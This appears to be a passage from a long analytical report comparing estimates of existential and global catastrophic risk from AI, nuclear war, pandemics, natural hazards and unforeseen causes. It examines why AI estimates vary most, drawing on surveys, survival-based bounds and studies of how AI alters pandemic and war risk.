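The extremes of such a small group can mislead, but the other answers point the same way. The six estimates listed for AI are 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The five listed for war are 20%, 20%, 21.5%, 25% and 40%. The variance of the AI answers is about four times that of the war answers. (The 18% in the table comes from Samotsvety's summary and is missing from its detailed list. The summary's overall estimate for war, 23%, is what the five listed answers and an 18% would produce together, so the list probably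 omits one forecaster.)

Only three people estimated the risk from biological weapons, so their agreement means less than it seems to. Their estimates also cover only deaths from weapons, since accidents fell under another category, where estimates ranged from 0.8% to 10%.

One forecaster gave a rare account of their own uncertainty, saying that their estimate for AI swung between 0.2% and 20%. That range of about 20 percentage points is half the gap between the group's lowest and highest answers, but its top is 100 times its bottom, a larger ratio than the group's. Some of the uncertainty may have come from the question itself, since another forecaster was unsure whether a war caused by AI should count as an AI disaster.

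### What AI researchers think now

Surveys of AI researchers are much larger than either of these exercises, which makes them a better guide to how divided opinion is on AI risk. However, they rarely cover other existential risks, so they can't show whether opinion is more divided on AI than on nuclear war.

In October 2023, after ChatGPT's release, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. They published the results in a journal two years later. Different respondents saw different versions of a question about how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Depending on the version, the median answer was 5% or 10%, and between 41% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance.

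*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% for the version of the question with the most responses (1,321). A mean three times the median is a sign that a minority of very high estimates pulls up the average. The question had no end date and included outcomes short of extinction, so its median isn't directly comparable to the XPT's 3% for extinction by 2100.

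Many of the survey's optimists and pessimists disagreed with each other and were also unsure of their own positions. For another question, respondents assumed that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, then divided 100% probability among five possible long-run results, from extremely good to extremely bad. Most (64%) gave some probability to both extremes. Among those who thought good results more likely than bad ones, 48% gave at least 5% to the extremely bad result.

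The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad result also fell, from 48% in the 2022 survey to 38% in the 2023 survey. The mean fell from 14% to 9%. The median stayed at 5%, so it doesn't reflect the decline in high estimates, which contribute most to the variance.

Newer figures are hard to find. The writer Richard Hanania quotes a survey "from December 2024" in which a quarter of researchers put the chance of extinction or extreme disempowerment at 1% or less, the median was 10%, and another quarter gave 25% or more. Those numbers almost certainly come from a reanalysis of 2023 data that AI Impacts, the organisation behind the large survey, published on 16 December 2024. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, said her team had also run a survey in 2024 and that the results were coming soon. But in November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial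 intelligence at 10%* (2026) still used the 1,321 answers from 2023 as its human comparison.

That paper put the same question to 241 language models from 33 developers. The 10% in its title is twice the researchers' median, but it probably doesn't count as a separate opinion. Language models learn from human writing, including a great deal about this question, so their answers are hardly independent of the researchers' answers.

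The most recent survey of researchers instead asked how plausible a major risk from AI was and how AI would affect humanity in the long run. Between 1 and 9 October 2026, the publication Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI research papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 30.4% thought it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% thought this somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible. On AI's long-run effect on humanity, 48.5% expected it to be very or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative and 9.7% extremely negative.

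Almost 40% of the respondents wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) describes what appears to be the same survey and reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. These figures can both be true if the larger one also includes those who would stop development altogether. The survey shows that researchers were still divided three years after the large survey, but it can't show whether the spread of their probabilities has grown or shrunk. "Very plausible" could mean 10% to one person and 70% to another, and a major risk to humanity need not be a risk of extinction.

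How often researchers mention existential risk unprompted also doesn't show how probable they think it is. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of the researchers surveyed raised existential risk, although a larger group worried about controlling future systems or aligning them with human aims. A researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry more about how companies are using AI today.

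Groups recruited through an interest in the subject give much higher estimates than AI researchers do. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a Harvard University audience that answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median. In February 2026, 59 people at a meeting of leading figures in existential risk and AI safety gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 from any cause, not only AI. Adding either group to a sample of AI researchers would widen the spread considerably.

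The 2023 researchers are less self-selected, but their answers still differ enough to change the total risk a lot. Ord's eight estimates for risks other than AI give a total of 8.7%. Adding the researchers' lower-quartile answer of 1% for AI raises the total to 9.6%, while adding their upper-quartile answer of 25% raises it to 31.5%. That is a difference of about 22 percentage points, even though it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. Estimates of nuclear war would have to differ by about 27 points to change Ord's total as much. The XPT's two medians for extinction from nuclear war differ by half a point, and even with the doubtful 3% they would differ by less than three points.

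## How well grounded are the estimates for the other risks?

Estimates for nuclear war and natural disasters change the total far less than estimates for AI do. Those estimates may be close together because the evidence is good, but people can also agree without good evidence. The evidence is strongest for natural risks, much weaker for nuclear war and engineered pandemics, and almost nonexistent for dangers that nobody has thought of.

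### Natural risks

Our species has survived for at least 200,000 years, which limits how high the natural risk of extinction can be. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) calculated this limit by assuming a constant natural extinction rate. If the annual rate is μ, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). At an annual risk of 1 in 14,000, a species would have about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so they consider any higher risk almost impossible. At 1 in 87,000, the chance would be one in ten, so the true risk is probably lower than that too.

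The limit becomes tighter if the record of survival starts earlier. The table converts the limits to risks per century.

| Record of survival | Probable limit (1 in 10 chance of surviving this long) | Near-certain limit (one in a million) |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 years (fossils from Ethiopia) | 0.12% | 0.69% |
| 315,000 years (a fossil from Morocco) | 0.07% | 0.44% |
| 2 million years (the whole genus *Homo*) | 0.012% | 0.07% |

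Ord's 0.01% for asteroids, supervolcanoes and exploding stars is just below the tightest of these limits, but he co-wrote the paper, so this isn't independent confirmation. Replacing his 0.01% with 0.69%, the loosest limit in the table, would raise his total only from 17.8% to 18.4%. The argument also covers natural dangers that nobody has identified, because humanity has been exposed to those for 200,000 years too.

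One objection is that only survivors can do this calculation. If humans needed a long time to develop language, writing and fossil dating, then anyone who can date a fossil will find that their species has already survived a long time, however dangerous the world is. This is called an observer selection effect.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues reply that in a very dangerous world, the few species that developed science would mostly have done so early. Suppose species go extinct after 1,000 years on average, and science takes an average of a million years to appear but could appear at any time. Nearly all species would die out before developing science, and the few exceptions would typically develop it after about 1,000 years. Those species would have short histories, so our long history is still evidence of a low extinction rate. In this model, correcting for selection raises the near-certain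 limit by at most a fifth and the probable limit by less than a factor of two.

The reply fails if science always takes close to 200,000 years to develop, because every species able to study the question would then have a record like ours, and we couldn't use ours to estimate the risk. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues find such a rigid timetable implausible. If extinction happened on average once every 10,000 years, the chance of lasting 200,000 years would be about 1 in 500 million (they give 1 in 200 million). For the reply to fail at that rate, an early start for science would have to be even less likely. They also point out that art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa by 164,000 years ago but became widespread in Europe and western Asia only about 45,000 years ago. This difference of more than 100,000 years between regions suggests that the timing isn't fixed.

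Other species provide a check that depends less on this judgement. Fossil estimates of mammal extinction rates go up to about 0.018% per species per century, well below the limits based on *Homo sapiens* alone. The median lifespan of species in the human lineage is about 620,000 years in the fossil record, or about 970,000 after correcting for missing fossils.

The argument has two gaps that matter more than observer selection. It applies only to dangers that have stayed constant or become smaller, and air travel may have made natural diseases more dangerous. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that for natural disease to pose an annual extinction risk of 1 in 1,000, modern conditions would need to have multiplied the old risk by at least 14, and perhaps by 870. The argument also covers only extinction, but a permanent collapse of civilisation could be an existential catastrophe too.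 Farming is only about 10,000 years old, and applying the same formula to that period gives a probable limit of 2.3% per century, about 20 times the limit for extinction.

### Volcanoes, solar storms and climate change

Researchers can estimate how often individual natural hazards occur, but different methods can still give very different answers. Samotsvety estimated the chance that volcanoes would kill more than a million people in a single year of the next decade. Its forecasters first judged that 3 to 10 eruptions in the past 2,000 years would kill a million people if they happened today, which implies a chance of 1.5% to 5% per decade.

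They then made a second estimate based on the sizes of eruptions. Large eruptions happen every 50 to 100 years but would kill a million people only if they struck near a big city that didn't evacuate in time. Very large ones happen every 500 to 1,000 years and might kill that many through wider disruption. Together, these gave a risk of 0.094% to 0.48% per decade. Samotsvety describes this as 5 to 35 times lower than the first estimate, though comparing the ends of the two ranges gives anywhere from 3 to 53 times. The forecasters trusted the lower estimate more, decided that their original count of eruptions had been too high, and settled on a range of 0.2% to 2%.

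Their estimates for solar storms range from 0.00066% to 0.71%, a factor of about a thousand. Most of that spread comes from uncertainty about how many people a storm would kill. Their methods gave a chance of between 4% and 11% per decade for a storm as large as the one in 1859, but they thought the chance that such a storm would kill a million people could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10.

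The frequency of the largest eruptions is uncertain, with estimates collected by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues ranging from one every 17,000 years to one every 1.1 million. Even the higher frequency doesn't imply a large risk of extinction. The biggest eruption of the past two million years happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it. All these disagreements are about disasters far smaller than extinction, so they don't change the limit on extinction risk inferred from how long humans have survived.

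That limit doesn't apply to climate change, which is mostly a human-made risk, but physical models do constrain estimates of the risk, though they help least with extreme warming. *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024), a report for the US government by the research organisation RAND, puts the chance of more than 4°C of warming at less than 1%. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues quote an older, rough figure of 1% for warming of 20°C, which would leave most of the planet too hot for people. The RAND figure may be lower partly because it covers only the next 30 years. Even a 1% existential risk from climate change would barely raise Ord's total.

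### Nuclear war

The world has gone about eighty years without a nuclear war since 1945. Applying the formula used for natural extinction to that record gives a probable upper limit on the risk of 2.9% per year, or about 94% per century, so the record is too short to rule out much. Willis and colleagues report that estimates of the chance of nuclear war this century run from negligible to more than 80%.

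The largest survey of nuclear experts comes from the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

| Group | Number | Median | Middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
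| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Members of the public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' written explanations show that the historical record does little to resolve their disagreement. Those with low estimates stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 and that deterrence gives leaders strong reasons for restraint. Those with high estimates stressed current tensions, the spread of nuclear weapons and the decline of arms control. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 and thought an invasion would roughly double the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. The estimates therefore depend partly on political forecasts, which could change quickly.

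Opinions diverge even more about how a particular crisis would develop. For Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), 36 specialists and forecasters considered hypothetical crises set in 2029, each of which had already killed 25 people. They estimated the chance that each crisis would escalate through a series of steps, ending in a nuclear attack on a US state. For one crisis involving China, their estimates of that final outcome differed by twenty orders of magnitude, from about 1 in 11 to less than 1 in 100 billion billion.

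Much of this gap comes from multiplying several guesses. With five steps, a 10% chance at each gives 1 in 100,000, while a 1% chance at each gives 1 in 10 billion. The estimates span twenty orders of magnitude but differ by only about nine percentage points, and they apply only if the crisis occurs. Still, the study is good evidence that the chance of nuclear war is not well known. The Carnegie Endowment also found no relationship between people's field of expertise and their estimates.

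A nuclear war would then have to end humanity's potential, and whether it would depends mainly on nuclear winter. In this theory, burning cities send soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out. The soot blocks sunlight for years, temperatures fall and harvests fail around the world. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed each step and found that the uncertainty accumulates from one to the next. Researchers are unsure how much material in a modern city would burn, how much soot the fires would produce or how high it would rise. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's arsenals contain. The National Academies committee ran no models of its own and did not estimate how bad any particular war would be.

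Scientists agree that enough soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about how much a nuclear war would put there. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) reports that researchers at universities and civilian agencies generally expect severe cooling, while scientists at the US nuclear weapons laboratories generally doubt it. Ross sides with the university researchers and argues that the laboratories have an institutional interest in a usable nuclear arsenal. That interest is a reason to check the laboratories' work closely, but it isn't evidence of how high soot would rise. A United Nations panel plans to report on the question in 2027.

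The announcement of CISAC's *Drell Lecture 2026* (2026), by the atmospheric scientist Brian Toon at Stanford University, says estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to the whole population. But even some very pessimistic models don't predict extinction. SDP Noticias' *El devastador número de muertes que provocaría una guerra nuclear mundial*, a Spanish-language news report, describes a 2022 study by Xia and colleagues in which the worst case left about 5.3 billion people without enough food. That would be the worst disaster in history, but billions of people might still survive it. Climate and crop models don't show whether the survivors could rebuild.

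Ord guessed that 2% of full-scale nuclear wars would end humanity's potential. In a paper with Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, he used 0.1% as an illustrative figure for extinction alone. Combining Ord's 2% with an 80% chance of war, near the top of the range in the RAND assessment, gives an existential risk of 1.6% and raises his total to 19.1%. Even with war that likely, about a third of nuclear wars would have to end humanity's potential to change the total as much as moving across the middle half of AI researchers' estimates does. Nuclear winter models are too uncertain to rule this out, but the findings described here give little support for it.

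### Engineered pandemics

There are no records of engineered pandemics to count, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017) tried three indirect methods to estimate the risk in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. They describe these as rough guesses.

Their first figure, 2%, is the median from the 2008 Oxford conference survey, which at least asked directly about extinction.

Their second method started from a risk assessment of laboratory research on potential pandemic viruses. The assessment put the annual chance that an accident in the United States would start a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie doubled this to include deliberate misuse, then multiplied by four, assuming that a quarter of the research happens in the United States. Finally, they assumed that 1 in 10,000 of the resulting pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, a number they call "somewhat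 arbitrary".

They also extrapolated from past violence. Deaths from terrorism and war roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in the death toll makes an event rarer by the same factor. For terrorism with biological and chemical weapons, that factor is about three. They extended this pattern to attacks that kill more than 5 billion people. They assumed one attack a year and a 10% chance that an attack this deadly leads to extinction, which gives an extinction risk of 1.4 in a million per year. A similar calculation for war gives 0.5 in a million.

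| Method | Existential risk per century |
|---|---|
| Survey of conference participants | 2% |
| Laboratory research | 0.00016% to 0.008% |
| Extrapolation from terrorism | 0.014% |
| Extrapolation from war | 0.005% |

The highest estimate, the survey's 2%, is 12,500 times the lowest. Most of that gap is between the survey and the calculated estimates. The survey's figure is about 140 times the highest calculated estimate, while the calculated estimates differ from one another by less than a factor of 100. (Millett and Snyder-Beattie list the survey's range as 0.05% to 2%, but the 0.05% is its figure for natural pandemics.)

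The survey respondents may have been too worried, but the calculations also have weaknesses. They leave out the possibility that technology will make advanced biological weapons much easier to build, which Millett and Snyder-Beattie consider the main source of future risk. The extrapolation from terrorism also assumes that a pattern seen in attacks with up to a few thousand casualties would hold for an attack that kills billions, and there is no particular reason why it should.

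There is some biological reason to expect the risk of extinction from disease to be low. The disease would have to reach isolated populations, kill even people with rare genetic resistance, and defeat every countermeasure. Disease is known to have wiped out only one mammal species, a rat on Christmas Island. On the other hand, the Western Abenaki, a Native American people, lost 98% of their population after Europeans brought new diseases. Someone designing a pathogen could also combine traits that rarely occur together in nature.

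Among the other named risks, engineered pandemics could come closest to AI in how much uncertainty they add to the total, because neither a long record of survival nor a good physical model limits the estimate. But nearly all published estimates are low, so they change Ord's total by less than three percentage points. To change it as much as the middle half of AI researchers' answers does, the estimates would have to range from near zero to about 26%, nearly eight times Ord's figure for engineered pandemics.

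### Unforeseen risks

Ord gives unforeseen anthropogenic risks the same 1 in 30 as engineered pandemics. The survival argument covers unknown natural dangers but not future inventions, and nobody can model a danger they haven't imagined.

History suggests that the figure shouldn't be zero. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that a century ago, existential risks from nuclear weapons or climate change might have seemed extremely implausible. Someone drawing up a list like Ord's in the 1920s would probably have missed most of the risks that now make up his total. But none of those dangers has yet caused an existential catastrophe, so although their discovery shows that lists are incomplete, we can't infer from it how probable the missing risks are.

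The 2008 conference survey allows a very indirect comparison with Ord's 3.3%. The survey's stated total risk was higher than its listed risks imply, and a leftover risk of about 4% would explain the difference. That is close to Ord's figure, but the leftover includes unlisted dangers that respondents could name.

Samotsvety's forecasters had a similar category for "the unexpected". Four of them gave chances of 15%, 20%, 20% and 30% that something missing from their list would kill a million people in a single year of the next decade. Their combined figure of 21% was the third highest on the list, behind war and natural pandemics, even though they had tried to include every plausible disaster. The four answers are fairly close together but are based on very little evidence. One forecaster suggested checking how many past catastrophes would have counted as surprises, which would give the estimate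 at least some basis.

### How RAND rated the evidence

A 2022 US law required an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks over the following 30 years. The resulting RAND report compares the evidence for six hazards in words rather than scores.

| Hazard | Willis and colleagues on the evidence |
|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | A geological record of major impacts, plus observations of objects near Earth |
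| Supervolcanoes | Clear evidence that supereruptions happen, but limited knowledge of when, where and with what global effects |
| Climate change | Robust near-term temperature forecasts, with more uncertainty about later decades and tipping points |
| Nuclear war | Good understanding of direct effects; indirect effects are harder to predict but better studied than those of many other global risks |
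| Pandemics | Strong evidence that natural pandemics will increase, but little on laboratory accidents or engineered diseases |
| AI | Little empirical evidence on likelihood or consequences, and little rigorous modelling |

AI has the weakest evidence overall of the six hazards, though the evidence on engineered pandemics is also poor. Willis and colleagues call the likelihood of an AI catastrophe "deeply uncertain" and say it depends on human decisions about how safely to build and use the technology. They give frequencies for asteroid impacts and large eruptions but no probability for AI.

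Weak evidence allows a wide range of estimates, but it can't by itself explain why AI contributes so much more than other risks to the spread in estimates of total risk. Engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks are also poorly understood, yet few people give either of them a 25% chance of ending humanity's potential this century. A quarter of the AI researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI at least that chance.

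## Can AI risk be counted separately from the other risks?

The combining rule treats the causes of catastrophe as independent, and AI probably fits that assumption worst. AI could help people start or prevent a pandemic or a war. The first existential catastrophe would also prevent any others from happening. Because of these links, AI's share of the total depends partly on which disasters the forecaster counts as AI disasters.

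### Why the estimates move together

The most familiar link between AI and the other risks is harmful. The Federation of American Scientists warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk* (2026) that more capable AI worsens existing dangers, including cyberattacks and the spread of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Anyone who expects very capable AI soon therefore has a reason to raise their estimates of several risks at once.

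AI may also protect people. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and 1.65 million if it is slow. Better drugs and vaccines could help against both these diseases and an engineered pandemic, though the diseases are not much like one.

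AI's protection against other risks can narrow or widen the spread of total risk estimates, depending on what people disagree about. If they disagree about how powerful AI will become, those who expect more powerful AI may give a higher figure for AI risk and a lower one for pandemics, which brings the totals closer together. If they disagree about whether powerful AI will be safe, the optimists may give low figures for both, which pushes the totals further apart.

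### Slow and rapid AI progress

The best data on how AI progress affects the total come from Wave 9 of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's repeated expert survey. The wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes the results. Experts estimated the chance of a global catastrophe, with the same 10% threshold as in the XPT, from AI and from any cause. They gave estimates for a slow-progress scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid-progress scenario, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The middle row below, which assumes neither scenario, comes from the institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

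| AI progress to 2030 | AI catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Any catastrophe by 2100 | AI's share in 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% | about 7% (implied) | about 30% |
| No assumption | 0.3% | 2% | 5% | 10% | about 50% (implied) |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 67% |

The institute calculated AI's share of the risk for each expert and then took the median. In the slow case, dividing the 2% risk from AI by its 30% share gives an implied total of about 7%. This total is rough because medians don't combine exactly, although the figures do match in the rapid case.

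Going from slow to rapid progress raises the risk from AI by 8 percentage points and the total by about the same amount. The total minus the AI risk is close to 5 points in every row. The medians don't show whether the experts thought that AI would hardly change the danger from pandemics and wars, expected its harm and its protection to cancel out, or had already counted AI-assisted pandemics and wars as AI catastrophes.

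The experts' written reasons were mostly about how much time governments and society would have to adapt. Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time. They disagreed about whether an AI disaster would reach 10% of humanity, because some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules first.

Superforecasters were less worried, with median estimates for an AI catastrophe of 0.1% by 2030, 0.88% by 2050 and 2.4% by 2100, according to insider.gr's Greek-language report of a Bloomberg article. Both groups' figures roughly doubled when they assumed rapid progress. The superforecasters' 2.4% is close to the 2.13% superforecasters gave in the XPT four years earlier, but the experts' 5% is far below the XPT experts' 12%. The gap between the groups is now 2.6 percentage points instead of nearly 10. LEAP draws on a different and larger set of experts,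 so the narrower gap doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

Superforecasters gave lower probabilities than experts for an AI catastrophe, but higher ones for smaller disasters. The median superforecaster gave a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. Superforecasters evidently expect AI to cause harm, and their low figures for catastrophe mostly reflect doubt that the harm would reach a tenth of humanity.

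The institute now also collects forecasts from four leading AI models. In September 2026 their median was 12.3% for an AI catastrophe by 2100 and 19% for any catastrophe, which makes AI's share about 65%. Their estimates for 2050 also varied, from 1.5% to 7.5%. Like other language models' answers, these forecasts are hardly independent of human opinion.

### Whether an AI-free catastrophe is still imaginable

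The LEAP forecasters who attributed a large share of the total risk to AI argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine. Those who attributed a small share to AI disagreed, and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks in their own right.

Taken literally, the first claim is too strong, because a natural pathogen can evolve without computers. Bridget Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of a catastrophe from natural pathogens by 2100 was 1%, and the biorisk experts' was 0.85%. The two groups differed less on this than on the other biological risks.

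By 2100, armies, hospitals and laboratories will probably all use AI, so it will be present in almost any disaster. Its presence alone wouldn't make it a cause, just as we don't call electricity a cause of war even though almost any modern war would involve it. A more useful test is whether the catastrophe would still have happened without AI, or with much weaker AI.

Some cases are hard to classify even with that test. LEAP forecasters mentioned routes including engineered pathogens, autonomous weapons and a nuclear conflict that AI escalates, as well as an AI that turns against humanity. One sceptic replied that deaths on this scale would probably involve human decisions, even if AI played a supporting role. This person and a pessimist could agree on how likely an AI-assisted war is and give the same total risk, but still give very different figures for AI risk because one calls the war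 a human disaster and the other an AI disaster.

### How AI changes pandemic risk

A 2025 study by the same institute, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, quantified one of the links. In it, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 skilled generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then re-estimated it under various assumptions about large language models (LLMs).

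| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting experiments | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The safeguards were measures to stop users from tricking AI models into giving dangerous help, and a legal requirement that companies selling synthetic DNA and RNA screen customers and orders. The pandemic estimate therefore depends on both what AI models can do and how well companies and governments control them, and both are uncertain.

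Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had matched them by April 2025. Given that result, the experts' answers, taken at face value, imply a risk of about 1.5%, unless safeguards had reduced it.

A later survey doesn't show such a jump. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues put a similar question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, and the median was again 0.3%. The respondents were different people, and some may have had more faith in safeguards. People may also react more strongly to an imagined advance in AI than to the same advance once it has happened. If so, estimates that assume some future AI capability will tend to exaggerate the link.

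The 77 forecasters also predicted the result of a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks relevant to building a virus. The median forecast was that 12% of novices with only the internet and 27% of those who also had LLMs would complete the three main tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after seeing the result, 26 lowered their estimate of outbreak risk, 30 kept it and nine raised it. Their median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

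The trial used models from mid-2025, so it is poor evidence of what later models can do. The forecasters recognised this, and their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that LLMs made novices five times as successful.

Before the trial, the middle half of their estimates ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. The range became much narrower after they saw the result and one another's forecasts. In the XPT, by contrast, months of argument hardly moved either side. This suggests that an experiment can resolve some disagreements that discussion can't.

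Ord's table gives a rough idea of how much this link could matter. If AI multiplied his estimate for engineered pandemics by five, as in the study's virology case, that estimate would rise from 1 in 30 to 1 in 6, and his total would rise from 17.8% to 29.2%. If the estimate instead rose in proportion to the increase that remained after safeguards in the study, from 0.3% to 0.4%, the total would be 18.8%. The estimate for unaligned AI stays at 10% in both cases, so a sensitivity analysis would attribute the whole 10-point difference between these totals to pandemics.

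This calculation probably gives too high a figure. An epidemic that kills 100,000 people is far from an existential catastrophe, and there is no reason to expect AI to raise the chance of both by the same factor. Ord was also estimating risk over a whole century and may already have allowed for some help from AI.

### How AI changes the risk of war

One member of Samotsvety spelled out how an estimate for war can depend on AI. This forecaster gave about a 40% chance of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within ten years. The chance of a war that kills more than a million people in a single year was about 60% with superintelligence, because it would be destabilising, and about 25% without it. Averaging the two gives:

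0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 25% = 39%

About 14 of those 39 points would disappear if the forecaster became certain that superintelligence was more than ten years away. An analysis that treated war as a separate cause would count all 39 as uncertainty about war.

A Samotsvety comment on AI risk starts from the same 40% chance of superintelligence and may come from the same person. It gives a 70% chance that AI would kill a million people in a year, including through AI-powered wars, if superintelligence arrives and 20% otherwise, for an overall chance of 40%. Suppose one person gave both estimates, 39% for war and 40% for AI. The chance of at least one of these disasters would be 63% if the two were independent, but only 40% if every such war were also an AI disaster.

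### Counting one disaster several times

If an army used AI to design a pathogen and released it during a world war, Samotsvety's rules would count the event under AI, under biological weapons and under the Third World War. This makes sense for estimating the full risk from biological weapons, because leaving out the AI-designed ones would make the estimate too low. But the estimates for the three categories can't simply be added together, because the same event would be counted three times.

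Suppose this event has a 1% chance of happening, and the chances of other catastrophes from AI, pandemics and war are 4%, 2% and 1%. If these four risks are independent, the correct total is 7.8%. Including the shared event in all three estimates raises them to about 5%, 3% and 2%. Combining those with the rule gives 9.7%, which is too high because the shared event is counted three times.

Counting the event under only one heading corrects the total, but the shares then depend on an arbitrary choice of heading. The estimate for AI risk is 5% if the event is counted there and 4% if it is counted under war or pandemics. Ord's heading is "unaligned AI", which suggests that a pathogen designed by an AI on a general's orders would go elsewhere in his table. A survey question about catastrophes caused by AI might well include it.

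The same problem arises within AI risk. GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), a press release about a study by the research group MIT FutureTech, reports that 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. On current trends, they gave 18 of these more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, defined as more than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of one or more causing a catastrophe would be at least 85%. The researchers warn against combining the estimates at all, because the categories overlap and may interact. For example, the study lists dangerous capabilities and AI-enabled weapons separately, but one could easily lead to the other.

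The simplest way to avoid double counting is to ask about a catastrophe from any cause, as LEAP did. An AI-designed pathogen then counts once, whether it is classed as an AI risk or a biological risk.

### When one catastrophe comes first

Even when causes don't influence each other, one can preempt another, because humanity can go extinct only once. Suppose AI alone would have a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, as in Shlegeris's estimate, and everything else in Ord's table alone would have an 8.7% chance. The total is then 54.4%. In about 4% of futures, both catastrophes would have struck, but only the earlier one happens.

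To divide the total between the causes, we need to know when each tends to strike. The simplest assumption is a constant hazard, meaning a risk that stays the same at every moment for as long as humanity survives. A cause with probability p on its own has a hazard per century of:

h = −ln(1 − p)

This gives a hazard of 0.693 for AI and 0.091 for everything else. At any moment the other causes make up 0.091 of the combined hazard of 0.784, so they come first in 11.6% of the futures that end in catastrophe. They therefore contribute 6.3 percentage points of the 54.4% total risk, and AI contributes the other 48. With Ord's 10% for AI, the other causes would contribute 8.3 points. Raising the AI estimate from 10% to 50% therefore lowers the contribution of nuclear war, pandemics and the other causes by two points, even though the estimates of those risks haven't changed.

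The timing of the AI risk affects how the total is divided among causes, but not the total itself. If all of the AI risk came at the start of the century, the other causes would contribute only 4.4 points, because half of all futures would already have ended. If it all came at the end, they would contribute their full 8.7. AI contributes between 45.6 and 50 points in every case, so the other causes can't reduce its share by much.

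A survey respondent who gives 50% for AI may mean the risk from AI alone, or may already have subtracted the futures in which another catastrophe happens first. The combining rule is right for the first kind of answer, but if the answers are of the second kind, the estimates should be added. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) does this with forecasts from the XPT, for a different purpose. It assumes that extinction and transformative AI (AI that radically changes society) rule each other out. It then adds the superforecasters' 0.9% for extinction by causes other than engineered pandemics to their 2.75% for transformative AI, to get a 3.65% chance that one of them happens.

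Competition between risks matters less for global catastrophes than for extinction. A disaster that kills 10% of people leaves 90% alive who could suffer another, and it might make another more likely by weakening governments.

### What is left of AI's share

The LEAP results show how much AI's share of the difference in risk depends on labels. As reported, nearly all of the 8-point difference between the slow and rapid totals falls under AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that AI-assisted pandemics and wars make up one point of the AI risk in the slow case and four points in the rapid case. If we count them under pandemics and war instead, the AI estimate rises by only 5 points between the two cases, and AI's share of the difference falls from nearly all to about 60%. The totals haven't changed, and AI progress is still the only thing that differs between the two scenarios.

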